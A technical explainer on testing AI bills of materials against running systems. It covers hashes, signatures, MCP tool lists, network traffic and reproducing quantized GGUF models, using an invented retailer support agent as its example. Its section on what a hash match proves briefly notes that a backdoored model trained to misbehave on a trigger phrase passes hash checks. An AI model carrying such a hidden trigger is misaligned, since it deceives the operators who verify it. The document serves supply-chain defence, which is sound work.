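# Testing an AI bill of materials against the running system: file hashes, signatures, log entries, tools and network traffic

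## What an AI bill of materials declares and which of its claims can be tested

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components inside a piece of software, including the libraries it uses and the libraries inside those. It gives each component's name, version and producer. Security agencies compare it to the ingredients list on a food packet. SBOMs are mainly useful when someone finds a vulnerability in a popular library, because an organisation with good SBOMs can look up which of its systems contain that library instead of having to search for it. Few organisations avoid this problem. The security vendor Black Duck scanned 947 codebases for a 2026 report and found open-source code in 98% of them, according to TechTarget's *Why CISOs should automate SBOM management with AI*.

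An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the software bill of materials (SBOM) to the parts of an AI system that ordinary software lacks, such as model weights, training datasets, outside services that host a model, and tools that an AI agent can call. Government texts mostly use the term "SBOM for AI", and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) treats the two terms as equivalent.

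Official definitions differ slightly on what an AI bill of materials describes. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries work with the European Commission, defines it as a structured record of the components "used in building an AI system". The French agency's page, ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), describes a map of "the components deployed". These two sets of components differ once somebody changes the system between building it and running it. To find such changes, a tester has to compare what the supplier declared with what the machine is running.

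### An example system

The checks are easier to follow on one concrete case, so here is an invented one. A retailer runs a customer-support agent, a program in which a language model reads customers' messages and acts on them by calling tools. The supplier who built the agent delivered an AIBOM with it, and the list declares:

- a language model in three files. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, and the supplier has quantized it to 4 bits: each weight now takes up about four bits where it used to take sixteen, and the files have new bytes as a result;
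- one adapter, a small file of extra weights that the supplier trained on support conversations and loads on top of the model;
- a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads, and a chat template, the pattern that arranges instructions and conversation into a single input. Each is one file;
- an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that the agent can find similar help articles. The retailer has no copy of it. It runs on a provider's servers, and the agent reaches it through an API (a programming interface);
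- two tool servers on the retailer's own machine. One handles tickets and offers four tools (search, read, open and update a ticket); the other handles mail and offers three (search, read and send);
- four network destinations: the embedding API, the mail API, the ticket service and a log collector.

That makes twenty claims: six files, one remote model, two servers, seven tools and four destinations. A real list would also include hundreds of ordinary software packages, which existing SBOM tools handle fairly well.

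### The evidence a tester can collect

The basic way to check the six files is by hash, a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a file's bytes. Changing even one byte in practice changes the hash, and for a sound algorithm such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore confirm that they hold the same file, even one of many gigabytes, by comparing 64 characters.

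The holder of a secret key computes a digital signature over a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A successful check shows that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file, but not that the statements in it are true.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, for example that a certain process produced a file from certain inputs. The statement can contain an entire bill of materials. OWASP CycloneDX, the project behind one of the main bill of materials formats, recognises an official type identifier for such statements, for use with tools such as in-toto, an open attestation framework.

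A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signing events. Signers or their tools submit each event, and auditors can check that the operator has not deleted or rewritten any entries. If the people who check signatures require a log entry, anyone who signs with a stolen key must leave a public record for the signature to be accepted.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for an agent to discover and call tools while it runs, and both tool servers in the example use it. The agent requests the list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and input formats, but the same server can return a different list later. Egress is the network traffic that leaves the system, which a tester describes by its destinations. A tester who controls the network can watch egress without the supplier's cooperation.

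### Where the claims sit in the file

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX began in 2017 in the OWASP community, a volunteer organisation for software security. The standards body Ecma International publishes version 1.7 as the December 2025 edition of its standard ECMA-424.

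Most of the testable claims in a CycloneDX file are in two sections, components and services. The components section is an inventory that can list software, hardware, machine-learning models and configurations. Each entry can include one or more hashes, along with the name of the algorithm used for each. The support agent's six files belong in this section. The services section covers external APIs that the software may call. For each one, a supplier can state the endpoint addresses, whether they require authentication, whether calls cross a trust boundary, what classes of data pass and in which direction they flow. The entry for the log collector could therefore give its address and state that it requires authentication, that data flows only outbound and that no customer data is sent. A tester on the retailer's network can check the address and, with more effort, the direction. Confirming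 that no customer data is sent is harder, because the connection will normally be encrypted.

In a third section, compositions, the supplier states how complete each part of the list is: complete, incomplete, incomplete for first-party or for third-party parts only, or unknown. If the tester finds an unlisted tool, it contradicts the supplier's claim only if the supplier marked the list of tools complete.

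SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added profiles for AI and datasets. A supplier describes a model as an AI package and a training set as a dataset package, and links them with a "trainedOn" relationship. Any element can include a hash. But most of the AI-specific fields, such as those for training information, known limitations, safety risk assessment and energy consumption, contain the supplier's own statements. Fixed fields help readers find these statements but do not make them checkable.

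OWASP CycloneDX's announcement of version 2.0, the next release, promises separate records for declared behaviour (what an agent may do, which tools it may call, where a human must approve) and observed behaviour (what the delivered system actually does). Each finding is to include the technique and tool used, the confidence, the time and the party asserting it, so one file can hold both a supplier's claim and an auditor's contrary finding. This is the right structure for testers, but the project notes that an agent can produce the record of observed behaviour itself when the work ships, for others to verify afterwards. Until someone else has collected the same evidence, that record is another declaration by the supplier's side. The project expects to release version 2.0 "this fall" and Ecma to approve it in December. On that timetable, version 1.7 is still the ratified standard in October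 2026 and the one testers will encounter.

### What the agencies ask suppliers to declare

The first of two sets of official guidance published in 2026 is specific to AI and came out on 12 May, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reported. Seven national agencies and the European Commission published it together, after Italy's ACN and Germany's BSI led the work. The guidance, from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, sets out fifty elements in seven clusters. The elements that matter most for testing are a hash for each model and the algorithm that produced the hash, a hash for each dataset, a signature by the author of the bill of materials, and a description of the system's data flow with its endpoints and the APIs of external services. "Tools used by the AI system" appears only as an example under infrastructure software, and no element covers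 what each tool can do, though researchers have proposed agent-specific bills of materials to cover this. The group also considered an element for an AI system's level of autonomy but left it out.

The second set, for software in general, followed on 29 July and replaced guidance from 2021. Eighteen bodies from fourteen countries, including CISA, endorsed it. It adds ten data fields, three of which matter here.

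One is the component hash, which the list's author computes over the "executable component artifact". An author without access to that artifact should enter the hash as unknown. In the example, the embedding model's hash should be entered as unknown because the supplier never held the file.

The list also includes its author's signature, which lets the recipient confirm who signed it and that nobody altered it afterwards. CISA and its partners distinguish the author, who generated the list, from the producer of the component. A retailer may therefore receive a valid signature from a consultancy that scanned another company's product.

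The generation context records whether the author made the list before, during or after the build, or at some more specific stage. This matters for AI systems because a tool that reads source code before the build will find an instruction to download a model at start-up, but it cannot identify which file arrives.

The July text also changes what a component's absence from the list means. The 2021 version required only top-level dependencies, while the new one calls for components at every depth, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*. The agencies want recipients to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect them if the vulnerable component is not listed. An SBOM that meets this standard therefore implies that the software contains no other components, which a tester can disprove by finding an unlisted one. SBOM authors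 should also distinguish information they do not have from information they are withholding.

The July text allows an SBOM to exclude files that are not code, and it defines the hash over something "executable". Model weights, tokenizers and chat templates are data, so a supplier could comply with the July text and still leave out all six files of the support agent. The G7 agencies also use the word "executable", but their example, "the hash of the weights or model file", makes it mostly clear that weights are covered. Neither text specifies whether a model in three files needs one hash or three. For AI systems in general, CISA and its partners acknowledge that useful data may fall outside their fields, but they only refer readers to the G7 text.

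In their short passage on validation, they write that the signature gives assurance that the list arrived as its author made it. They place checks of the list's accuracy and completeness out of scope, which leaves that work to the tester, but they suggest using open-source repositories or binary-analysis tools to detect unlisted components. Binary analysis finds libraries, but it will not detect a retrained adapter or an undeclared network destination.

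Both texts are guidance and create no duty. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, contrasts the voluntary G7 text with parallel obligations under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. For ordinary software, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a machine-readable SBOM in their technical documentation by 11 December 2027.

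The G7 clusters group claims by subject, and nearly every cluster mixes claims about things a tester can obtain with claims about things only the supplier can know.

| Cluster | Elements | Easiest claim to test | Hardest claim to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author's signature | Stage at which the author made the list |
| System | 9 | Endpoints and external APIs | How a provider uses the data it receives |
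| Models | 13 | Hash of the weights | How the producer trained the model |
| Datasets | 10 | Hash, if the tester has the dataset | Where the data came from |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Installed libraries | Hardware at a remote provider |
| Security | 4 | Authentication on an API | Robustness training |
| Performance | 2 | Latency | Past incident resolution times |

The agencies also accept a link to a document as the entry for the licence, the training methods and the use of data. A tester can confirm that the link works and that the document exists. The list then meets the guidance, even though nobody has checked any facts about the model.

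### Sorting the claims by how one can check them

For a tester, the access a claim requires matters more than the cluster it belongs to. Some claims can be tested from the files alone. Anyone who can read the deployed weights, adapter, tokenizer and chat template can compute their hashes and compare them with the declared ones. A match is about as strong as evidence gets in this field, but it shows only that these are the declared files. Checking whether the program loads them, or loads others from a different directory, requires inspecting the running process.

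Cryptographic checks can test who made a statement, when they made it, and whether anyone has changed it since. They rely on signatures on the bill of materials and on the model itself (for which suppliers have a separate format), attestations about how a file was produced, and log entries. Because these are checks on statements, a tester can use them to identify who is responsible if a statement is false.

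Other claims, such as the seven tools and the four network destinations, can be tested only by observing the running system. The tester requests the tool list from each of the two MCP servers and records where packets go. A single connection to an unlisted address proves that the list of destinations is incomplete, but a week without one shows only that none occurred that week under that load.

Outsiders cannot settle some claims, mainly those about training data. Suppose the supplier declares a dataset, gives its hash and hands over the file. A matching hash shows that the file is the declared one, but not that the model was trained on it, or only on it. Outsiders also cannot confirm claims about the sources of the data, the labelling, the training methods or most security measures taken during development. An auditor inside the supplier's company, with training logs and a budget to repeat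 part of the run, could check more of these claims than the retailer can.

Access can also change which kind of claim something is. The embedding model's hash would be a claim about bytes if the retailer had the weights, but they are on a provider's servers, so the hash belongs with the claims that a customer cannot verify directly.

### How the list comes to be wrong

A tester also has to consider who might have caused an error in the bill of materials, because a check that reliably catches errors from one source can be useless for errors from another.

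The most common cause of these errors is a failure to keep the list up to date. TechTarget describes a list becoming inaccurate as soon as a developer merges an update or a build pulls in a newer version. In the example, the supplier retrains the adapter in July and ships the new file, but leaves June's hash in the list by mistake. Comparing the file's hash with the listed one reveals the outdated entry immediately. CISA and its partners ask for a new SBOM with every new build or release, and a supplier who follows that advice avoids most such errors. They acknowledge that cloud services may change so often that issuing a new list each time would overwhelm both the supplier and the customer.

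A careless supplier produces a list that is wrong from the start. Incomplete scans and poor package metadata lead to an inventory that looks reliable but is incorrect, and automated tools can miss components that a program loads only at run time. A scanner that looks for code packages will miss the chat template and a tool that an MCP server registers when it starts. Comparing hashes for each listed item does not reveal these omissions, so the tester has to start with the components in the system and check whether each one is on the list.

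A dishonest supplier is harder to catch, because it chooses what to declare knowing which checks will follow. It will give correct hashes for files the customer can read and make false statements about what the customer cannot inspect, such as the training data or the model behind an API. It may also comply with its declaration only on the day of the test. It therefore matters a great deal who collects the evidence. A hash from the supplier's own status page only repeats the supplier's claim, so it adds no evidence, unlike a hash the tester computes from the disk.

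Finally, an intruder may change the system after an honest supplier has signed an accurate list. If the intruder swaps the adapter but leaves the list alone, the signature is still valid but the hash comparison fails. If the intruder also edits the list, the signature check fails. The change is harder to detect if the intruder controls the machine on which the tester computes the hashes, because the intruder can make the hashing program print the values in the list. The tester then has to read the disk from another machine or rely on remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of which software was loaded.

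A valid signature on the list does not rule out any of the four causes. A supplier can sign a list that is outdated, carelessly made or deliberately false, and an intruder can alter the system without touching the list. A procurement department that asks only for signed AIBOMs is protected against tampering with the document but against little else.

### The four adverse results

Every check compares a declared item with an observed one, and the comparison can go wrong in four ways. An item is *undeclared* if the tester observes it but the supplier did not list it. It is *missing* if the supplier listed it but the tester does not find it, despite having enough access to see it. It is *mismatched* if its declared and observed values, such as file hashes, differ. It is *unverifiable* if the tester lacks the access needed to check it.

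A little notation keeps the counting honest. Let *D* be the set of declared items, *C* the part of *D* that the tester has the access to check, and *O* the set of items observed. Then:

- undeclared items are those in *O* but not in *D*;
- missing items are those in *C* but not in *O*;
- mismatched items are those in both *C* and *O* whose values differ;
- unverifiable items are those in *D* but not in *C*.

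The remaining items, which are in both *C* and *O* with equal values, have passed. Every item in *D* is passed, missing, mismatched or unverifiable, so a test report that gives only passes and failures omits any unverifiable items. Undeclared items are outside *D*, so a percentage of "claims verified" doesn't include them.

The scheme depends on how the tester matches declared items to those found in the running system. If someone replaces the adapter and renames the file, a tester who pairs files by name will report one missing adapter and one undeclared file, while a tester who pairs them by role, such as "the adapter that the program loads", will report one mismatch. Both results describe the same event, so a report should state its pairing rule before it gives any counts.

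The length of a test causes a similar difficulty with destinations. A file missing from the disk can be reported immediately, but a destination missing from the traffic may just not have been used during the test. For example, if the agent sends no mail during a two-hour test, the mail API will not appear in the traffic. It is better to make the agent send a mail and check again before reporting the API as missing.

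In the example, if the supplier's list is accurate and the retailer fully controls its own machine and network, nineteen of the twenty claims should pass. The retailer cannot verify the remaining claim, the identity of the embedding model, because the traffic shows that the agent calls the declared address but not which model answers there.

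## Comparing the hashes of deployed files with the declared hashes

The hashes declared for the support agent's six files (three for the model and one each for the adapter, the tokenizer and the chat template) are the easiest claims on its list to test, because hashing a file takes a single command. Finding the deployed copies is harder, and hashing any other copy doesn't test what the agent is running.

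### The procedure

The tester first decides which files to check and whether to match them to the list's entries by name or, as here, by role. For the support agent, a sensible scope is every file that the serving process (the program that loads the model and answers requests) reads and that can change the agent's answers.

Next, the tester finds the files that the serving process has opened, because some AIBOMs describe only the files in the registry, the online store that the model came from. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), for example, used a generator from the OWASP GenAI Security Project that takes a model's name on Hugging Face, a public registry, and builds the AIBOM from the repository information there. Such an AIBOM can be accurate for the repository even if the retailer's machine runs different files.

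Linux lists the files that each process currently has open or mapped into memory, but a program may read a small file at start-up and close it immediately, which removes it from the list. The tester therefore restarts the service under a tracing tool that logs every file the process opens. The tester also sends the service some requests, because some servers load an adapter only when a request needs it. The same path can lead to different files inside and outside a container, so the tester has to follow each path from inside the container.

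The tester then hashes these files with a tool the supplier does not control, ideally from another machine that reads a snapshot of the disk. The prototype in *AIBoMGen* (2026) is more convenient because a verifier only uploads a file and the record made during training, and the service computes the file's hash and compares it with the recorded one. If the supplier runs that service, the retailer is relying on the supplier's own program to report a mismatch. The prototype can also download all the recorded files from storage and check them at once, but that tests the stored copies and not the ones on the retailer's machine.

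The results go into a manifest that lists each file's path, role, size, hash algorithm and hash. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition for AI security, recommends a single signed manifest for all of a model's files, because signing them separately could let them become inconsistent with each other. The model-signing format of OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, also lists every file with its hash. Some schemes, such as the one in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), add a hash for the whole directory.

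A single hash for several files is useful only if the tester knows how the supplier computed it. Joining three files end to end and hashing the result gives a different value from hashing a list of their three hashes, and either value changes with the order of the files. If the supplier declares one hash for the three-file model without explaining the method, the tester may have to report the claim as unverifiable despite having all three files.

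Finally, the tester compares the manifest with the AIBOM in both directions, because a script that loops only over the declared entries misses any extra files. CoSAI suggests that registries could reject models containing files that the manifest does not cover. IBM tells users verifying its Granite models to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files, but its verification command skips two paths that belong to the version-control system git. Such exceptions are reasonable, but an intruder can hide a file in a skipped path, so the tester should confirm that the serving process opens nothing there.

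### Files that people leave out

Hashing only the weights covers nearly all of the bytes but misses changes to other files, where a few kilobytes can alter the agent's behaviour just as much.

Swapping an adapter doesn't change the model's own files, so all three model hashes still match. In the Intel Labs preprint *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) argue that a check has to cover the model, the adapter and the link between them. They add that a deployment may combine several models, adapters and prompt templates while it runs. The tester should also record which adapter the server selects, because a server can hold ten adapters with correct hashes and load the wrong one.

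An altered tokenizer can give the model different input for the same text. A line added to the chat template can reach the model in every conversation without any customer seeing it. A change to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions for each conversation, can do the same. The system prompt may be stored in a database or an environment variable, where a search for files will miss it, but the tester can export the text and hash the export. Configuration files control settings such as the maximum input length and how random the answers are. Some models come with their own loading code, which runs with the server's permissions.

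The support agent's list covers the adapter, the tokenizer and the template but not the system prompt, the configuration or any loading code. These omissions do not necessarily breach the official guidance for ordinary software, because CISA and its partners say only that an SBOM *may* include security-relevant files such as configuration files.

Common Python formats for saved models can execute code during loading, so a check after loading comes too late. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, presents a Python tool that checks a saved model before the program loads it.

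Modelstamp also records the version of Python and of selected packages, because a file's hash can match even when the software that loads the file has changed. In 14 controlled scenarios, the tool reported the relevant changes and ignored unrelated ones. Dhekne built both the tool and the scenarios, and calls the choice of relevant packages an approximation. A changed package version is a reason to retest the agent, but it does not show that the agent now behaves differently.

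### Image hashes, version names and placeholders

A container image packages a program with its libraries, and the image's hash covers everything in it. The hash covers the model only if the supplier put the model in the image. *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes another common arrangement, in which the model sits on separate storage that the container attaches when it starts. Anyone who can write to that storage can replace the model without changing the image's hash. Conversely, a security update to one library changes the image's hash but not the model files. A matching image hash shows that the container started from the declared image, but the tester still has to hash the model.

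A version name is weaker still. CISA and its partners define it as an identifier that the producer uses to specify a change, so it depends on the producer remembering to update it. A tag such as "latest" is meant to point to different files over time. The instructions for cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images, tell users to sign an image by its hash rather than by a tag, because they might otherwise sign an image they did not intend to. If the AIBOM identifies the adapter only as "version 2.3", the tester can confirm that a file with that label exists but has no declared hash to compare it with. Recording the observed hash is still useful, because comparing it with the hash at the next test will reveal any change.

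Placeholder files cause false mismatches. Many model repositories use Git LFS, a Git extension that stores large files elsewhere and leaves a short text file in place of each one. This placeholder contains the size and SHA-256 hash of the real file. A tester who downloads the repository without fetching the large files will hash the placeholders instead, which is why IBM tells users to fetch the real files first. A supplier can make the same mistake when writing the list, in which case the deployed file is correct and the declared hash is wrong. The size of the hashed file usually reveals the mistake, because a placeholder is only roughly 130 bytes long.

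Before reporting a mismatch, the tester should also check that the declared and computed hashes use the same algorithm, and that no tool converted a text file's line endings between Windows and Linux formats. For the agent's 4-bit model files, the declared hash must be the one the supplier computed after quantizing them, not the original developer's.

### The gap between checking and loading

Suppose the tester hashes the adapter at 9:00 and the service loads it at 9:05. An intruder with write access has five minutes to replace it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

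The reverse can also happen. If the service loads an altered adapter on Monday and the intruder puts the original back on Tuesday, a tester who hashes the file on Wednesday will find a match while the agent is still running on the altered weights. The hash of a file on disk is good evidence of what is in memory only if nobody could have changed the file between loading and hashing. On Linux, if someone replaces a file that the process still has open, the system marks the old file as deleted, and the tester can hash it through the process's handle. This doesn't work for a file that the process has already read and closed.

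Read-only storage reduces the chance that files change between being hashed and being loaded. The tester puts the files on a volume that neither the service nor its users can write to, hashes them there, and restarts the service from that volume. An administrator could still attach a different volume, but that is harder to do unnoticed than overwriting a file.

Hashing a model at load time further narrows the window in which the file can change between the check and its use. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it from disk into memory. Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer who co-edited the CoSAI paper, gives the same advice in an OpenSSF article: "verify it every time you use it". Sigstore's Kubernetes tool automates this by running a small container that verifies the model. The serving container starts only if the verification succeeds.

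The project describes that tool as alpha software. The tool acts only on workloads that carry a particular label when they start. The serving container also reads the model after the check has finished, and the sample configuration does not attach the storage as read-only, so the files could change between the check and the load. A stricter loader would read each file into memory once, hash those bytes, and build the model from them.

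Even then, the weights usually have to move from the main processor's memory to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. Spoczynski and Melara consider this transfer another point where someone could tamper with the weights. They propose hashing on the GPU, inside a hardware-protected environment, but their comparison lists hardware attestation as requiring Intel's forthcoming technology.

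### How long hashing takes

A check at every start is practical only if it is fast. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each takes up

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB,

and at 2 GB a second, hashing it takes 140 ÷ 2 = 70 seconds. The same model at 4 bits takes up about 35 GB, or 17.5 seconds.

Some machines hash more slowly than 2 GB a second. Dhekne measured about 310 MiB a second, or 3.3 seconds for one GiB. At that rate, the 140 GB model would take a little over seven minutes. Spoczynski and Melara claim that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. This is consistent with Dhekne's rate, which gives about five minutes, but not with 2 GB a second, which gives 50 seconds. Hashing speed depends on whether the processor has built-in instructions for the hash algorithm and on how quickly the disk delivers the data.

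Ordinary SHA-256 processes a file in order, so hashing one file can use only one processor core. For larger models, CoSAI recommends hashing each file separately, so that several cores can work at once, and splitting extremely large files into portions. If the 35 GB model consists of three equal files, three cores hashing 2 GB a second each will finish in about six seconds, provided the disk can supply 6 GB a second. Hashing a file in portions produces different values from hashing it whole, so the supplier and the tester have to split it in the same way.

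Even a seven-minute wait for the check hardly matters in an audit. The delay matters more to an operator whose service starts extra copies of the model when traffic rises, because each new copy would have to wait for its own check.

### Sentry: hashing on the graphics processor

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) tried to remove most of that wait by hashing on the GPU. Their system hashes the weights after they are loaded into GPU memory, so it checks the copy the GPU will use, not the file on disk.

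A GPU is fast because it runs thousands of small tasks at once, so hashing the weights sequentially would leave most of it idle. Sentry therefore uses a Merkle tree. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. It can also keep a hash for each layer of the model, which is useful when someone has retrained only some of the layers.

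Loading a model leaves its layers scattered across GPU memory, and Gan and Ghodsi compared three ways of hashing them. Copying all the layers into one continuous block doubled the memory needed. Hashing layer by layer saved memory but was usually the slowest. Leaving the layers where they were and using a lookup table to find them was the fastest in most settings, and needed 54 MB of extra memory for the largest model, compared with 8.6 GB for copying.

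The tests of Sentry covered five models, from 60 million to 1.6 billion weights, on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of memory. The baseline was Sigstore's standard method, using Python's hashing library on a 64-core AMD processor. With the layers left in place, Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the baseline. The 269-fold speedup was for the largest model, GPT2-XL, with the SHA-3 algorithm. Hashing GPT2-XL on the AMD processor takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm.

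For SHA-256, the gains on the same GPU ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across the three layouts, because modern processors have special instructions for that algorithm. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached a gain of 52 times on GPT2-XL.

The baseline hashes sequentially, so it can use only one of the 64 cores at a time, while Sentry's tree uses the whole GPU. A Merkle tree spread over all 64 cores would be a closer comparison and would probably shrink these gains.

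The experiments also used models much smaller than the largest in use. A 140 GB model would not fit on the 48 GB card, and the tests did not cover models split across several GPUs. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to work with GPUDirect, which can load data from storage straight into GPU memory, but in their tests GPUDirect ran in a compatibility mode that still passed the data through the main processor's memory.

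Sentry hashes only the weights in GPU memory, not the rest of the file, and combines the results in a tree, so its value will differ from the file's SHA-256 hash in an AIBOM even if nothing has changed. For a tester to compare Sentry values, the supplier would have to compute and declare one as well. The tokenizer, template and system prompt would still need ordinary hashes. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the machine running the check is secure, so Sentry does not help against an intruder who controls that machine.

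### A worked comparison

Suppose the retailer's tester traces the support agent from start-up, hashes every file that the process opens, and pairs each file with the declared file that has the same role. The second and third model files and the tokenizer match their declared hashes. The table shows shortened hashes for the other three declared files and for one undeclared file that the tester found.

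| Role | Declared hash | Observed hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, file 1 of 3 | 4be1…90c7 | 4be1…90c7 | Match |
| Adapter | 9d02…1f6a | c7f3…08be | Mismatched |
| Chat template | 61aa…e254 | Process opened no such file | Missing |
| Loading code | Not listed | 2e5c…77d1 | Undeclared |

The tester has to compare all 64 characters of the hash. Eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, so an ordinary computer can find a variant of a small file that matches them in a reasonable time.

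The match shows that the process opened the first model file as declared. Three other files also match, so four of the six file claims pass.

Once the tester has ruled out a placeholder or a different hash algorithm, the mismatch shows that the adapter's bytes differ, but not why or by how much. The tester then asks the supplier which release has the observed hash. If the supplier's dated release records show it as July's retrained adapter, the list is probably outdated, and the supplier should issue a new one. If the supplier does not recognise the hash, the retailer should stop using the adapter and treat the machine as possibly compromised.

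The missing template may still be on the disk with the correct hash, so a tester who hashed the model's folder without tracing the process would have passed it. The agent must be formatting its conversations somehow, perhaps with a default template built into the server software, and the tester needs to find the format it uses. The fault may lie in the retailer's settings rather than in anything the supplier delivered.

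The undeclared file is the most urgent of the four to examine, whether or not the supplier marked its list of components as complete. The file contains code that runs whenever the model loads, and there is no declared hash to check it against to confirm that it came from the supplier. Loading code is usually short enough to review by reading it, which isn't practical for a file of weights.

### What a match proves

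A match proves that the deployed file has the same bytes as the file that the list's author hashed, but not that those bytes are safe. Dhekne points out that a model that was already malicious when the tool recorded its hash can pass every later check. So can a model trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, because its hash is as stable as any other model's.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the supplier described the file honestly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that the hash of a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) authenticates the file but doesn't show how it was produced. With some ordinary software, an outsider can rebuild the program from its source code and compare the hashes. Repeating a training run would not produce identical bytes, so a different hash would not show that the supplier's account was false. For example,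 the support agent's supplier declares that it trained the adapter on support conversations, but the adapter's hash could still match if the supplier had used customers' private mail instead.

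## Checking models that were converted after signing or run on a provider's servers

Nobody can check the adapter's history by retraining it, but a tester can sometimes repeat a model's quantization exactly, which takes much less computation. The support agent's three model files need this check. The open-weight model's developer may have signed its 16-bit weights, but that signature does not cover the supplier's 4-bit files. Matching hashes show only that the retailer has the supplier's files, not that the supplier made them from the developer's weights.

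The embedding model is a harder case, because the retailer has no file to hash.

### What goes into a quantized file

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied quantized models in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. This is a popular open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. The bytes of a GGUF file depend on five inputs:

- the full-precision weights;
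- the recipe, which sets the number format for each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix in one layer);
- the calibration data, which are statistics about how much each weight matters, collected by running the model on sample text;
- the other components that GGUF packs into the same file, such as the tokenizer, the chat template and descriptive metadata;
- the build environment, meaning the version of the quantizing program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor.

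A signature on the converted file shows who made it, but a supplier could add a backdoor while quantizing the weights and still produce a valid signature. To check that the file was converted faithfully from the source, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the two results byte for byte.

For ordinary software, programmers call this practice reproducible builds. The Linux distribution Debian can reproduce more than 96% of its packages in its own tests. Most of the remaining differences between builds are incidental, such as timestamps and folder names, and a tester can strip them out, but in a quantized model the build environment changes the weights themselves.

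The reason is rounding. The quantizer divides the weights into small blocks and stores a short code for each weight and a scale for each block. A weight is roughly its code times its block's scale. To choose a scale, the quantizer tries several and keeps the one with the smallest error. Some compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once, while others round after each operation. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 + 0.006 gives 5.61 if rounded only at the end, but 5.62 if the product is rounded too. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference that small can change which one the quantizer picks, which also changes the codes in that block.

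### How many published models a stranger could rebuild

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they read the header of one representative file and looked for the full-precision source, the quantizer's version, the calibration file (if the publisher had used one) and any record of the build environment. No repository had everything their protocol requires for a bit-for-bit rebuild.

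This result was partly inevitable because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. No publisher could have passed on the file's metadata alone, so the search also covered the model cards, where publishers describe their models. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp release, but none named the compiler, the target processor or the rounding setting.

The sources were much easier to find. An outsider could obtain the weights and any calibration data for 148 of the 198 repositories. That count includes cases where the public weights come from the model the repository names as its base, which may be the version before retraining rather than the one that was converted. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file.

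The score of 0 out of 198 therefore measures what publishers disclose, not whether the files can be rebuilt. A tester can also guess the environment, rebuild the file and compare the bytes. A match is convincing even if the environment was a guess. Liu and Tsai estimate that at least three of the 198 representative files would pass this way, because they rebuilt those three themselves. A fourth that they tried did not match, and they did not measure the rate for the whole sample. For 44 of the files, mostly in simpler or custom formats, they also had not shown that the environment affects the output.

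### The rebuilding trial

The trial used four repositories from one publisher who discloses more than most. Each contained the full-precision file, the calibration file and two quantized versions, one at about 4 bits and one at 8. Following the model cards alone reproduced one of the eight quantized files, an 8-bit one.

The cards had left out two settings. The first was the format of each tensor. A card would name a standard 4-bit preset, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. The tester can recover these choices from the header of the published file, which lists each tensor's format. The second was whether the compiler fuses multiplications and additions. With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86 processors, the usual type in servers and PCs, and five matched on arm64, the type in recent Macs.

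The file that failed on both came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts its code to the machine it is compiled on. None of the six configurations tried reproduced it. The two extra failures on arm64 were harmless because, in one tensor of each file, all-zero blocks had different codes for the same numbers. An exact comparison still rejects such files, so the tester should rebuild on the publisher's type of processor where possible.

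All these matches are between weights, compared tensor by tensor. A hash of the whole file can differ even after a perfect rebuild, because the quantizer writes the local path of the calibration file into the metadata.

The calibration file has to come from the publisher. Liu and Tsai tried to regenerate one from the same text, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the regenerated file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

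Publishers could remove much of the uncertainty for new files by using one compiler setting to turn fusing off. In the paper's test, a model with 1.5 billion weights was quantized into four formats on both types of processor. Only one format came out identical on the two machines with default settings, but all four did with fusing off. Turning it off had a negligible effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the measurement error. The proposal to turn fusing off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

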